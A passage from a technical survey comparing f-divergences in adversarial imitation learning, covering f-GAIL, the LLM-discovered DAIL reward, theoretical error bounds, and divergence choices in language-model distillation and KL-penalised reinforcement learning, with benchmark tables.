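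| Humanoid | 80 | 5,391 | 7,268 | 7,034 | 5,772 | 9,180 | 10,400 |

The other two tasks were Reacher and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Across all six tasks, f-GAIL was best or tied for best in 19 of the 23 combinations of task and amount of data. This is a strong result, though slightly weaker than the paper's claim that f-GAIL was always best.

It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the learned divergence. AIRL and Ke and colleagues' method both target reverse KL, yet their scores differ by more than 2,000 on Walker2d with four demonstrations and by about 1,500 on HalfCheetah with 25, so implementation details can evidently matter as much as the divergence. The robot can also fall in Walker2d and Humanoid, where the leads are large, and the paper describes no correction for how the reward's sign affects episode length.

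The learned functions weren't arbitrary, since they changed little with the amount of data and were similar for related tasks such as Hopper and Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues also report that the values of T were closer to the perfect-match point, and less spread out, under f-GAIL than under GAIL or reverse KL. But T scales with f, so this comparison means little unless all the methods use the same scale.

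### Judging a divergence by its results

An alternative is to train with a divergence, measure how good the result is, and then adjust the divergence. *Meta-Learning Divergences of Variational Inference* (a different Zhang and Li, with colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to approximate one probability distribution with a simpler one. An inner loop fits the approximation by minimising the current divergence. An outer loop scores the approximation with a separate measure and changes the divergence to improve the score.

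The method also keeps f convex in a neater way. Its network outputs the logarithm of u²f″(u), so f″ is positive whatever the weights are. In imitation learning, u²f″(u) is the slope of the policy's reward with respect to the log-ratio ℓ, so the same network could represent any smoothly increasing reward.

In one test, the method fitted single bell curves to two-peaked targets. When the outer score was an alpha-divergence with α = 0.5, the method learned α = 0.52. When the score was total variation, a learned f-divergence beat the best learned α on all ten test problems. These problems are much easier than imitation, because the inner loop is short enough to differentiate through and the method can evaluate the target density up to a constant.

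### The search behind DAIL

Chirra and colleagues apply the same idea to adversarial imitation, where differentiating through a whole training run is impractical. They search over reward formulas that are written as code and take the discriminator's logit as input. They train a policy with each formula and score it by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to coincide with the other. Computing this score requires neither a density ratio nor the task's true reward.

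The search began with the rewards of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, plus log D. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received 20 pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote a new formula for each pair. The researchers trained 16 agents on every new formula and kept the ten best formulas for the next generation. The 200 candidates took about three hours on Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The winner was

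r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

On the search game, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting formulas. These gains are likely to be inflated because it was selected as the best of 200 candidates on that same game, so the tests on other tasks matter more.

### Does the formula work elsewhere?

Chirra and colleagues tested DAIL on two other MinAtar games and on five robots in Brax, a physics simulator, with 16 seeds per task. On MinAtar, DAIL clearly beat all four starting formulas. On Brax, it had the highest mean, though AIRL's median was slightly higher. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on Brax but badly on MinAtar, and FAIRL did badly on both. DAIL also beat GAIL on the search game with a different policy optimiser.

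They compared DAIL with rewards from three more divergences as well. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert.

| Task | DAIL | Squared Hellinger (α = ½) | Chi-squared (α = −1) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
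| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

On the five robots, squared Hellinger averages 1.02 and DAIL 1.00, so a standard divergence did as well as the discovered formula. Squared Hellinger failed completely on the two games, probably because of the reward used in the test rather than the divergence itself. That reward was √u − 1, whose average under the learner is never positive, so an agent can gain by ending an episode early. This is possible on the games, where episode length varies, but not on the robots, where it is fixed. Chirra and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor MinAtar scores of AIRL and log D. They didn't test the reward √u, which also belongs to squared Hellinger and is always positive.

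Sign can't explain DAIL's lead over GAIL, since both rewards are always positive. That lead depends on how the discriminator is regularised, as these averages over three MinAtar games show:

| Discriminator regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

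GAIL was ahead with an entropy bonus and also with no regulariser, though in the second case the gap was about the size of the statistical error. The search used a gradient penalty and kept all other settings fixed, so it favoured formulas that suit those settings. The older rewards had no comparable tuning.

The gains from evolving whole reinforcement learning algorithms can depend heavily on the baseline. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite up to five components of standard algorithms and improved the average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. On nine locomotion tasks, the median gain was 20% when they started from their own implementation, but 2.6% when they started from stronger public ones. Results also varied by seed, with one evolved program scoring 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 on the same task across three seeds. *Evolutionary Discovery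 of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also evolves an agent's learning rule, but neither project revisits the imitation reward.

### Why a reward that is flat at low ratios may help

The discovered reward always lies between 0 and 1, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that this stabilises training. *Right in the Right Way* uses a hand-chosen reward with the same range, the discriminator output D. It multiplies this reward by a correctness score, so a negative reward would penalise correct answers, and an unbounded one would make training noisy.

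But a bounded range isn't the whole explanation. Chirra and colleagues also tested the two factors of their formula separately on the search game. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, but the tanh factor did worse than the product, and the sigmoid, which is D, did worst. The three differ most at low ratios. At ℓ = −1.8, the sigmoid is 0.142, the tanh factor is 0.027 and the product is 0.004.

Training does reach these low ratios. Chirra and colleagues recorded log-ratios with a tail down to about −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour.

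| Log-ratio ℓ | DAIL's reward | GAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| −1 | 0.032 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 1.313 |

At ℓ = −2, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's is less than 1%. In a game of variable length, a GAIL agent can therefore collect a fair amount of reward just by surviving, but a DAIL agent has to behave somewhat like the expert. This explanation applies less well to the robots, whose episodes all have the same length.

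The evolved formulas are weaker evidence about high ratios. In a repeat of the search on Space Invaders, three of the top five formulas fall again when ℓ is large, so they fail the convexity test. The learner seldom visited pairs with such high ratios, which is probably why the search didn't penalise these formulas. A search on Breakout found DAIL's formula again, multiplied by two, in third place.

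### Does the discovered reward belong to a divergence?

The discovered reward passes the convexity test, although Chirra and colleagues write that it corresponds to no valid f-divergence. The disagreement comes from two readings of "correspond". Since sigmoid(ℓ) = u/(1 + u) and ½(tanh(ℓ) + 1) = u²/(1 + u²), the reward in terms of u is

r(u) = u³/((1 + u)(1 + u²)).

On one reading, the policy's average reward should equal minus the divergence, so f(u) = −r(u) plus a constant. Chirra and colleagues use this rule to derive FAIRL's reward. They are right on this reading, because r is close to u³ near u = 0, which curves upwards, so −r curves downwards and isn't convex.

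The other reading, which the convexity test uses, is that a small policy step on the frozen reward should lower the divergence. Here

f″(u) = u(u² + 2u + 3)/((1 + u)²(1 + u²)²),

which is positive for every u above 0. Integrating gives the generator

f(u) = u[½ arctan u + ¼ log(1 + u²) − ½ log(1 + u) − π/8 + ¼ log 2].

It satisfies f(1) = 0 and gives the learner in the running example a divergence of 0.030. Chirra and colleagues' rule for GAIL and AIRL leads to the same conclusion. FAIRL is the reverse case, because its reward passes on the first reading but fails on the one that matters for training.

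The generator also shows that, for an expert with several behaviours, DAIL's divergence stays finite both when the learner drops a behaviour and when it does something the expert never does. In the three-action example, the divergence is lower for the mixed policy until the harmful action's probability reaches about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for JS. The search's demonstrations came from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they provided no basis for favouring either kind of policy.

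## What can theory guarantee for each divergence?

A small forward KL, reverse KL or JS divergence limits how far the learner's reward can fall below the expert's, and the limit is almost the same for all three. The guarantees depend much more on what a method compares (single actions, occupancy measures or whole trajectories) and on whether the policy class contains the expert.

### From a divergence to lost reward

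Suppose the task has a true reward r between 0 and 1, which the learner doesn't know. Since a policy's expected discounted return J is its average reward divided by 1 − γ, the learner falls short of the expert by

J(E) − J(π) = Σ (ρE − ρπ) r / (1 − γ).

The sum is largest when r is 1 wherever the expert has more weight than the learner and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation, TV = ½ Σ |ρE − ρπ|, so the gap is at most TV/(1 − γ). In the running example with γ = 0.5, TV is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. If only passing on the left earns a reward, the expert gets 0.7 and the learner 0.5, so the gap equals the bound.

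Xu, Li and Yu (2020) extend this bound to other divergences in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) for either direction of the KL. For JS, they apply the inequality to each of its two KL terms. The TV between either distribution and the mixture M is half the TV between expert and learner, so TV ≤ √(2·JS).

For example, a KL of 0.02 means that TV is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, so the learner loses at most 10. A JS of 0.005 gives the same guarantee.

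These bounds give no reason to prefer one divergence over another. At the obstacle in the running example, TV is 0.2, and the bounds on it are 0.203 from forward KL, 0.209 from reverse KL and 0.205 from JS. The JS bound is close to the others because its formula makes up for the smaller scale of JS. When the policy is far from the expert, the bounds can become useless. TV can't exceed 1, so once KL is above 2 or JS is above 0.5, the bound on TV is above 1 and implies nothing about the return.

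A large divergence doesn't imply a large loss either. If the learner drops a behaviour that takes up 1% of the expert's time but otherwise copies the expert, forward KL is infinite, but TV is 0.01, so the learner loses at most 1 out of 100. The same limit applies when reverse KL is infinite because the learner spends 1% of its time on something the expert never does.

### Rare failures do separate the divergences

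The divergences give different guarantees for narrower questions, such as how often the learner can crash. We can sort all state-action pairs into "crash" and "everything else" and compare only the total probabilities of the two groups. Merging pairs never raises an f-divergence, so any bound on the full divergence also holds for the divergence between these totals. The table assumes the expert spends a millionth of its time in a crash, and its three rows all give the same general bound, TV ≤ 0.1.

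| Divergence from the expert | Most time the learner can spend in a crash |
|---|---|
| Forward KL of 0.02 | 2.0% |
| JS of 0.005 | 1.4% |
| Reverse KL of 0.02 | 0.3% |

The order reverses for behaviours the learner drops. If the learner does something only a millionth of the time, a forward KL of 0.02 means the expert does it at most 0.3% of the time, while a reverse KL of 0.02 allows up to 2%. The choice of divergence therefore matters most when one of these rare errors does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

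### What occupancy measures leave out

Ke and colleagues use the same merging argument to prove that the divergence between two policies' trajectories is at least the divergence between their state-action frequencies. Picking a random time step from a trajectory gives a state-action pair, and the picking rule is the same for both policies. Many trajectories merge into each pair, and this merging cannot increase the divergence. Ke and colleagues also give a formula for the gap between the two divergences, but the last step of the derivation is valid only for the KLs.

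Occupancy measures don't record the order of events. Suppose a road has two obstacles, and the expert passes both on the left or both on the right, with equal probability. The learner chooses a side independently at each obstacle, also with equal probability, and the state doesn't record its earlier choice. The two occupancy measures are identical, so every f-divergence between them is zero. But between the trajectory distributions, forward KL is 0.693, JS is 0.216, and reverse KL is infinite because half of the learner's runs switch sides and none of the expert's do.

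Matching occupancy measures rather than trajectories does no harm if the reward adds up over state-action pairs, because the occupancy measure then determines the return. The difference matters if switching sides is itself dangerous and the state doesn't show that a switch has happened. If the expert's choices depend only on the current state, a policy that perfectly matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches its trajectories.

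Ke and colleagues would prefer to match trajectories, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. With 10 states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of states, far too many to estimate their frequencies from demonstrations.

### What can finite data measure?

The bounds above require the exact divergence, which we can't compute from a finite data set. In a continuous space, the demonstrations are isolated points, and a policy with a smooth distribution has zero probability of producing any of them exactly. Against those points, every such policy has infinite KL in both directions, a JS of ln 2 and a TV of 1, however well it imitates the expert. Ke and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the two distributions, the only guaranteed upper bound on reverse KL is infinity.

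Adversarial methods give a useful measure of how far the learner is from the expert because the discriminator can't separate every expert sample from every learner sample. Xu and colleagues analyse this with a "neural network distance", the largest difference between the expert's and the learner's average value of any function the discriminator can represent. This distance depends on the discriminator class. It is always zero if the discriminator can represent only constants, and it is large even for an excellent learner if the discriminator can memorise the demonstrations.

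One bound on GAIL's loss shows a trade-off in how flexible to make the discriminator. The loss is at most the sum of three errors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and divided by 1 − γ. The errors come from a limited policy class, a limited sample and imperfect optimisation. A more flexible discriminator increases the sampling error, but it also lowers the reward factor because the true reward is easier to build from the discriminator's functions. The bound assumes that some combination of those functions reproduces the true reward, and it uses a simpler distance in place of JS.

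In one set of MuJoCo experiments, GAIL did better with a moderate gradient penalty on the discriminator (a weight of 0.1 or 1) than with no penalty or a weight of 10. The penalty favours functions that change slowly, so a nominally JS method with heavy regularisation measures something smoother than the JS divergence.

Reverse KL is especially hard to estimate through the tangent-line bound, because the discriminator's ideal output is unbounded. It equals −1/u, where u is the ratio of expert to learner density. If the learner visits a state a thousand times as often as the expert, the ideal output there is −1,000. An ordinary classifier is easier to train because its logit there is only −6.9, but the logit also grows without limit in magnitude if the classifier can separate the two data sets perfectly. Forward KL has a similar problem, since its bound averages an exponential of the discriminator's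 output over the learner's data.

Ke and colleagues suggest adding random noise to both the expert's and the learner's behaviour so that the two distributions overlap. The measured divergence then depends largely on the amount of noise. If the learner's action is 0.1 away from the demonstrated one, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5, while a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 50. They also note that a distorted estimate may still be good enough for training, because the learner only has to minimise the divergence, not measure it.

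### How errors grow over a long task

Xu and colleagues compare BC and GAIL in tasks with finitely many states and actions. Their bound for BC uses the average KL between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in the expert's states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's expected return is at most √(KL/2)/(1 − γ)² below the expert's. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because errors compound. GAIL compares occupancy measures, which already include the states that follow a mistake, so its bound contains the factor only once.

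With γ = 0.99 and a KL of 0.02, the bound for occupancy measures limits the loss to 10 out of a possible 100. The BC bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100. BC would need a KL of 0.000002 to guarantee a loss of at most 10.

This doesn't show that GAIL is better, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because a KL of 0.02 is harder to reach between occupancy measures than between action probabilities. They also call the BC bound tight up to a constant, citing an example where one decision determines the rest of the run. The loss in that example is proportional to KL/(1 − γ)², without the bound's square root. At γ = 0.99 the loss is 9.9, while the bound is about 295. On three MuJoCo tasks with three demonstrations each, BC fell behind GAIL as γ rose, but with many demonstrations the two were competitive.

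*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) derives similar bounds for a wider range of methods. It treats imitation as matching "moments", which are averages of functions of states and actions. In the table, T is the number of steps, ε is the mismatch per step that remains after training, and H is roughly how many steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. The bounds omit constant factors.

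| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Bound on the loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own runs | Trial runs | εT | GAIL |
| Long-term values in the expert's states | Nothing | εT² | BC, ValueDICE |
| Long-term values in its own states | Trial runs and an expert who answers queries | εHT | DAgger |

One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a run lasts T = 100 steps, and a wrong action in the first state sends the learner over a cliff, where it stays for the remaining steps. A learner that makes this mistake 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect loses about 10 steps' worth of reward on average. Its error in the expert's states averages 0.1/100 = 0.001 per step, and multiplying by T² = 10,000 gives the loss of 10. The mismatch between the occupancy measures is about 0.1, a hundred times larger, because the learner spends about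 10% of its time at the bottom of the cliff.

These bounds assume that the discriminator's functions include the true reward, up to scale, and that training gets close to the solution of the game between learner and discriminator. Getting close can be much harder for methods that match rewards. In a task that branches two ways at each of 20 steps, such a method may have to search more than a million routes, while matching actions in the expert's states involves only 20 separate choices between two actions.

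None of these growth rates depends on f. This fits the benchmark results, in which f-IRL did far better than BC whichever of the three divergences between state frequencies it minimized.

### How many demonstrations does behavioural cloning need?

The εT² bound starts from a given error per step, ε. Foster and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth by also working out how small ε becomes with n demonstrations. In the cliff example, n demonstrations contain n examples of the first decision, so the learner's chance of getting it wrong is roughly 1/n, however long the run is. The average error per step is then about 1/(nT), and multiplying by T² gives a loss of only T/n.

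Their general result assumes that the policy class contains the expert and has a finite number of policies, |Π|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectories is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert is deterministic, the loss of return is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 100 and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 14.

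The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so until then it makes no difference which one we follow. A run with a disagreement loses at most R.

A method's guarantee may be in a different divergence from the one it minimises. Behaviour cloning (BC) minimises forward KL on the training data, but its guarantee is in squared Hellinger distance, which barely changes if the learner misses a single rare behaviour.

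An expert that acts randomly can be harder to imitate, because the error can shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The 1/√n rate is multiplied by a term that measures how much the expert's random choices affect its future reward. This term is zero if all those choices are equally good. For example, a driver who randomly passes an obstacle on the left or right is no harder to imitate in this respect if neither side is better.

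Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general, even if it can query the expert during training. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of the same order for adversarial methods that learn a model of the environment.

These guarantees avoid an extra penalty for long tasks only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural network policies do. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with the length of the task, and the quadratic growth returns if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Querying the expert can help in that case.

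The guarantees also suit discrete actions better than continuous ones. If a deterministic expert steers at an exact angle, a learner whose steering is off by 0.001 never repeats the expert's action, so the Hellinger distance is at its maximum. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes this objection and cites a proof that, in some continuous control problems, errors grow exponentially with task length whatever the learning procedure.

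### When no available policy matches the expert

The choice of divergence matters more clearly in theory when the policy class doesn't contain the expert. Suppose the expert does something odd in one run out of 1,000, and the learner can choose between only two policies. The first copies the other 999 runs perfectly but never does the odd thing. The second is nearly useless but gives every action some probability. The forward KL from the expert to the first policy is infinite, so BC picks the second as soon as the odd run appears in the data. The squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the first policy is only 0.001.

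Rohatgi and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the expert is never more than W times as likely as any available policy to take an action. Then, with enough data and at a fixed confidence level, BC's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most about T log W times that of the best available policy. The alternative estimator that avoids the factor of T replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so one nearly impossible trajectory can't dominate the result.

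They also show that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a factor of at least order T in the worst case. This worst case is rather artificial, because its best available policy has an error of only 2⁻ᵀ.

Simple inequalities suggest that JS has a similar advantage to the alternative estimator. JS always lies between 0.25 and 0.69 times the squared Hellinger distance. The policy with the lowest JS therefore has a squared Hellinger distance from the expert at most 2.8 times that of the best available policy, regardless of task length. Neither KL has this property, because either can be infinite for a policy that is almost perfect. This supports Orsini and colleagues' suggestion that GAIL's reward did better on human demonstrations because JS is bounded. However, the 2.8 bound assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest JS, which adversarial training doesn't guarantee.

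*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that can't avoid all mistakes must interact with the environment to learn which ones are harmful. Its algorithm, STILE, picks the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrations under a worst-case test. The loss is at most 6/(1 − γ) times the TV between the expert and the best available policy, plus a sampling error that shrinks with the number of demonstrations. If that TV is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 6 out of 100 with enough data. The result requires a finite policy class and known environment dynamics. It bounds how much data the learner needs, but not how much computation.

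They also analyse a more practical approach that starts the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations. This can fail if the learner can't reach those states by itself. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. They prove that it helps to add starting states that good achievable policies would visit.

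*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes an earlier result that makes a stronger case for querying the expert. Any offline method that learns a policy directly can need exponentially many samples, while an interactive algorithm called NAIL avoids this.

### Why the Wasserstein distance avoids some of these problems

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart two behaviours are, not on the ratio of their probabilities, so it is not an f-divergence. If the learner's steering angle is always 0.01 away from the expert's exact angle, every f-divergence is at its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. It also stays finite and informative when the demonstrations are a list of isolated points.

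The Wasserstein distance has its own bound on lost reward. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss is at most L times the Wasserstein distance, divided by 1 − γ. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 1 out of 100. As Xu and colleagues explain, the Wasserstein distance corresponds to a discriminator that can be any function with a slope of at most 1, though a real network can represent only some of these functions.

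The designer has to choose how to measure distance, for example how many degrees of steering count as much as a metre of position. The bound is also weak where the reward changes suddenly, as it does at the edge of an obstacle. The Wasserstein distance doesn't prevent averaging either. In the earlier steering example, where the expert's peaks are at −3 and +3, the distance is 2.2 for a bell curve centred on the obstacle and 3.0 for one centred on a peak, so minimising it favours the policy that crashes.

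## What has imitation by language models shown about the choice?

The direction of the KL has a fairly consistent effect on how varied a language model's text is, but no divergence has consistently produced the best task scores. The evidence comes from distillation, in which one language model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), and from reinforcement learning, in which a penalty often keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. In both, researchers can calculate probabilities that an adversarial imitation method would have to estimate with a classifier.

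### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The student model is the policy, and the teacher model is the expert. For example, if the text so far is "The car passed the obstacle on the", the teacher might give "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while the student gives each 0.5. Then u is 1.4 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", as in the running example, and any f-divergence between the two models' predictions can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

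Distillation therefore needs no discriminator. It also avoids part of the exploration problem, because a loss computed over the whole vocabulary trains the student even on tokens it never samples. The teacher can score any text, including the student's own, so it is more like the expert in DAgger, who labels new states, than a fixed set of demonstrations.

The usual distillation loss compares next-token probabilities, not occupancy measures. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that most methods ignore how the choice of one token changes the text that follows. This biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. Distillation is therefore a better test of the divergence between action probabilities than of how well a method matches states.

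### Whose text, and which divergence?

The KL between two models' distributions over text is a sum of KLs between their next-token probabilities, averaged over the teacher's text for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL. So researchers often treat training on the teacher's text as forward KL, and scoring the student's own text with the teacher as reverse KL. But a designer can combine either source of text with either direction of the next-token KL.

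| Divergence at each token | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Forward KL between whole texts, as in behavioural cloning | Similar to DAgger |
| Reverse KL | A hybrid | Reverse KL between whole texts, if the gradient includes effects on later text |

*E²-OPSD* (2026) credits training on the student's own text to two methods from 2023, MiniLLM and generalised knowledge distillation. MiniLLM uses reverse KL, while generalised knowledge distillation also explores mixtures of forward and reverse KL.

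Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from that of the training text by training a student with 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems, using teachers of three sizes. They measured the student's entropy, the average of −log π over its next tokens, which is higher when the text is more varied. Forward KL raised the entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text led to slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low variety often associated with training on the student's own text therefore comes mainly from reverse KL, which is usually used with it. The experiment used one run per setting, and it doesn't show which student solved more problems.

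For forward KL, the size of the increase is predictable. A language model computes a logit for each token and converts the logits to probabilities. At a minimum of the forward KL, multiplying all the logits by a number very close to 1 leaves the loss unchanged to first order. This is possible only if log π has the same average under the student as under the teacher, which gives

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

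averaged over the training text. The fair-coin learner in the running example satisfies this, since 0.693 = 0.611 + 0.082. A student that can't match its teacher thus ends up too random, not overconfident. Ordinary training on text is also forward KL, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for OLMo 2, a family of open language models.

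Reverse KL has no equally simple rule. In a small simulation, it usually made the student less random than the teacher, but more random when there were too many contexts to learn or when the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this reversal on average in their large models.

The source of the text may matter more for other outcomes, such as forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* concludes from tests on language models that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it trains on text from the current model, not because of the KL penalty. Models also forgot substantially less under supervised training when they generated new training text for each pass through the data, but using text from the initial model alone was not enough to achieve this.

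### Which divergence gives the best student?

In four comparisons from 2026, students were trained on their own text with different divergences, and the rankings of the divergences disagree. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reverse KL did best, JS was moderately stable, and forward KL collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to forward KL forcing the student to cover the teacher's whole distribution in contexts the student had written. But in *DOPD* (2026), JS did better than either KL direction.

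The other two studies aimed to make models safer through self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information about the task. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transferred safe behaviour from widely used languages to languages with less training data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two tests, so lower is better.

| Divergence | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
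|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but *EOPSA* (2026) found forward KL best, ahead of both reverse KL and JS. It scored models on reasoning as well as safety. Measuring only attack success favours a model that concentrates on refusing, because a model that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result.

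Implementation details also make the rankings hard to compare. *EOPSA* computed its divergences over only 512 tokens at each step. Zucchet and Linderman found that such shortcuts can noticeably change the student's entropy. The effect depends on whether the student or the teacher selects the tokens, and on whether the method discards the remaining probability or treats it as one extra token. Zucchet and Linderman also report that a 2026 self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues describes its loss as reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

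Self-distillation also risks making a model's predictions more certain with each round. Extra information makes the teacher's predictions more certain, reverse KL makes the student's more certain still, and that certainty carries over to the next teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on chemistry questions, its entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed when they updated the teacher to match the student at every step, even with a mixed divergence. As long as the entropy didn't collapse, the settings they varied changed performance by only a few percentage points.

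### A target that keeps only correct answers

The expert can also be a filtered version of a base model. Kruszewski and colleagues start from a model that writes mathematical proofs and define the target as the same model with every proof that the proof checker Lean rejects removed. The correct proofs keep their relative probabilities.

If the base model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a theorem, the target gives each correct proof five times the probability that the base model gives it. The ratio u between the target and the current policy is easy to calculate because only the success rate is unknown. Estimating that rate from four attempts per problem worked about as well as estimating it from 128.

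The reward is u^α, up to scale and a constant, with a cap on very large values. Suppose the policy produces one correct proof too rarely, so its u is 10, and another too often, so its u is 0.5. At α = 1, which is forward KL, their rewards are 10 and 0.5, and an incorrect proof gets 0. At α = 0.001, the two correct proofs get 1.002 and 0.999, and an incorrect proof still gets 0. The policy then learns almost nothing except which proofs are correct, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

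Kruszewski and colleagues trained a prover with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 200 problems. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@256 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
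|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| α = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.75 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.25 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.1 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.005 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.001 (almost reverse KL) | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |

This is the clearest test of α in the work discussed here, because nothing else in the method changed. Lower values of α made single attempts more accurate but left more problems unsolved after 256 attempts. About 70% of the gain in accuracy came below α = 0.25. Kruszewski and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the divergence into a penalty for incorrect answers and a penalty for distorting the proportions of the correct ones. As α approaches 0, only the penalty for incorrect answers grows without limit, so a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety.

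The differences in coverage are modest. Each problem counts for half a percentage point, so the gap between α = 1 and α = 0.001 is 13 problems. All the results come from one base model and one type of task.

In *APO*, Wang found a much smaller effect. APO samples eight answers to each question and assigns them target probabilities, with higher probabilities for answers with higher rewards. If only one answer is correct, its target probability is about 0.75. Wang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school-competition maths problems. Three versions of APO, one with α fixed at 0.6 and two that adjusted α during training, reached about the same reward as two existing methods, one of which used forward KL.

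But reward measures accuracy and would not reveal a loss of variety. Wang also reports that values of α below about 0.3 consistently caused the entropy to collapse without clearly improving the reward. Kruszewski and colleagues got their most accurate models at far lower values, so a range of α that is safe for one target may not be safe for another.

### Staying close to an earlier model

Reinforcement learning can also use a divergence to keep a model close to a reference model, usually its own starting point. Training rewards the model for correct answers and penalises it for moving away from the reference. The standard penalty is reverse KL. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that without such a penalty, maximising reward makes the model's distribution collapse.

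Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replaced the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or JS. Before training, they had the starting model answer each question eight times. On questions the starting model nearly always got right, the trained model learned to imitate its saved correct answers. On the rest, it was trained to increase reward with no divergence penalty. The forward KL version therefore combines reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning of the starting model's own answers.

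They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using a data set called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on another set of query tasks called Spider, and on maths problems that were not used in training. The maths column averages pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, one try | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
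| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
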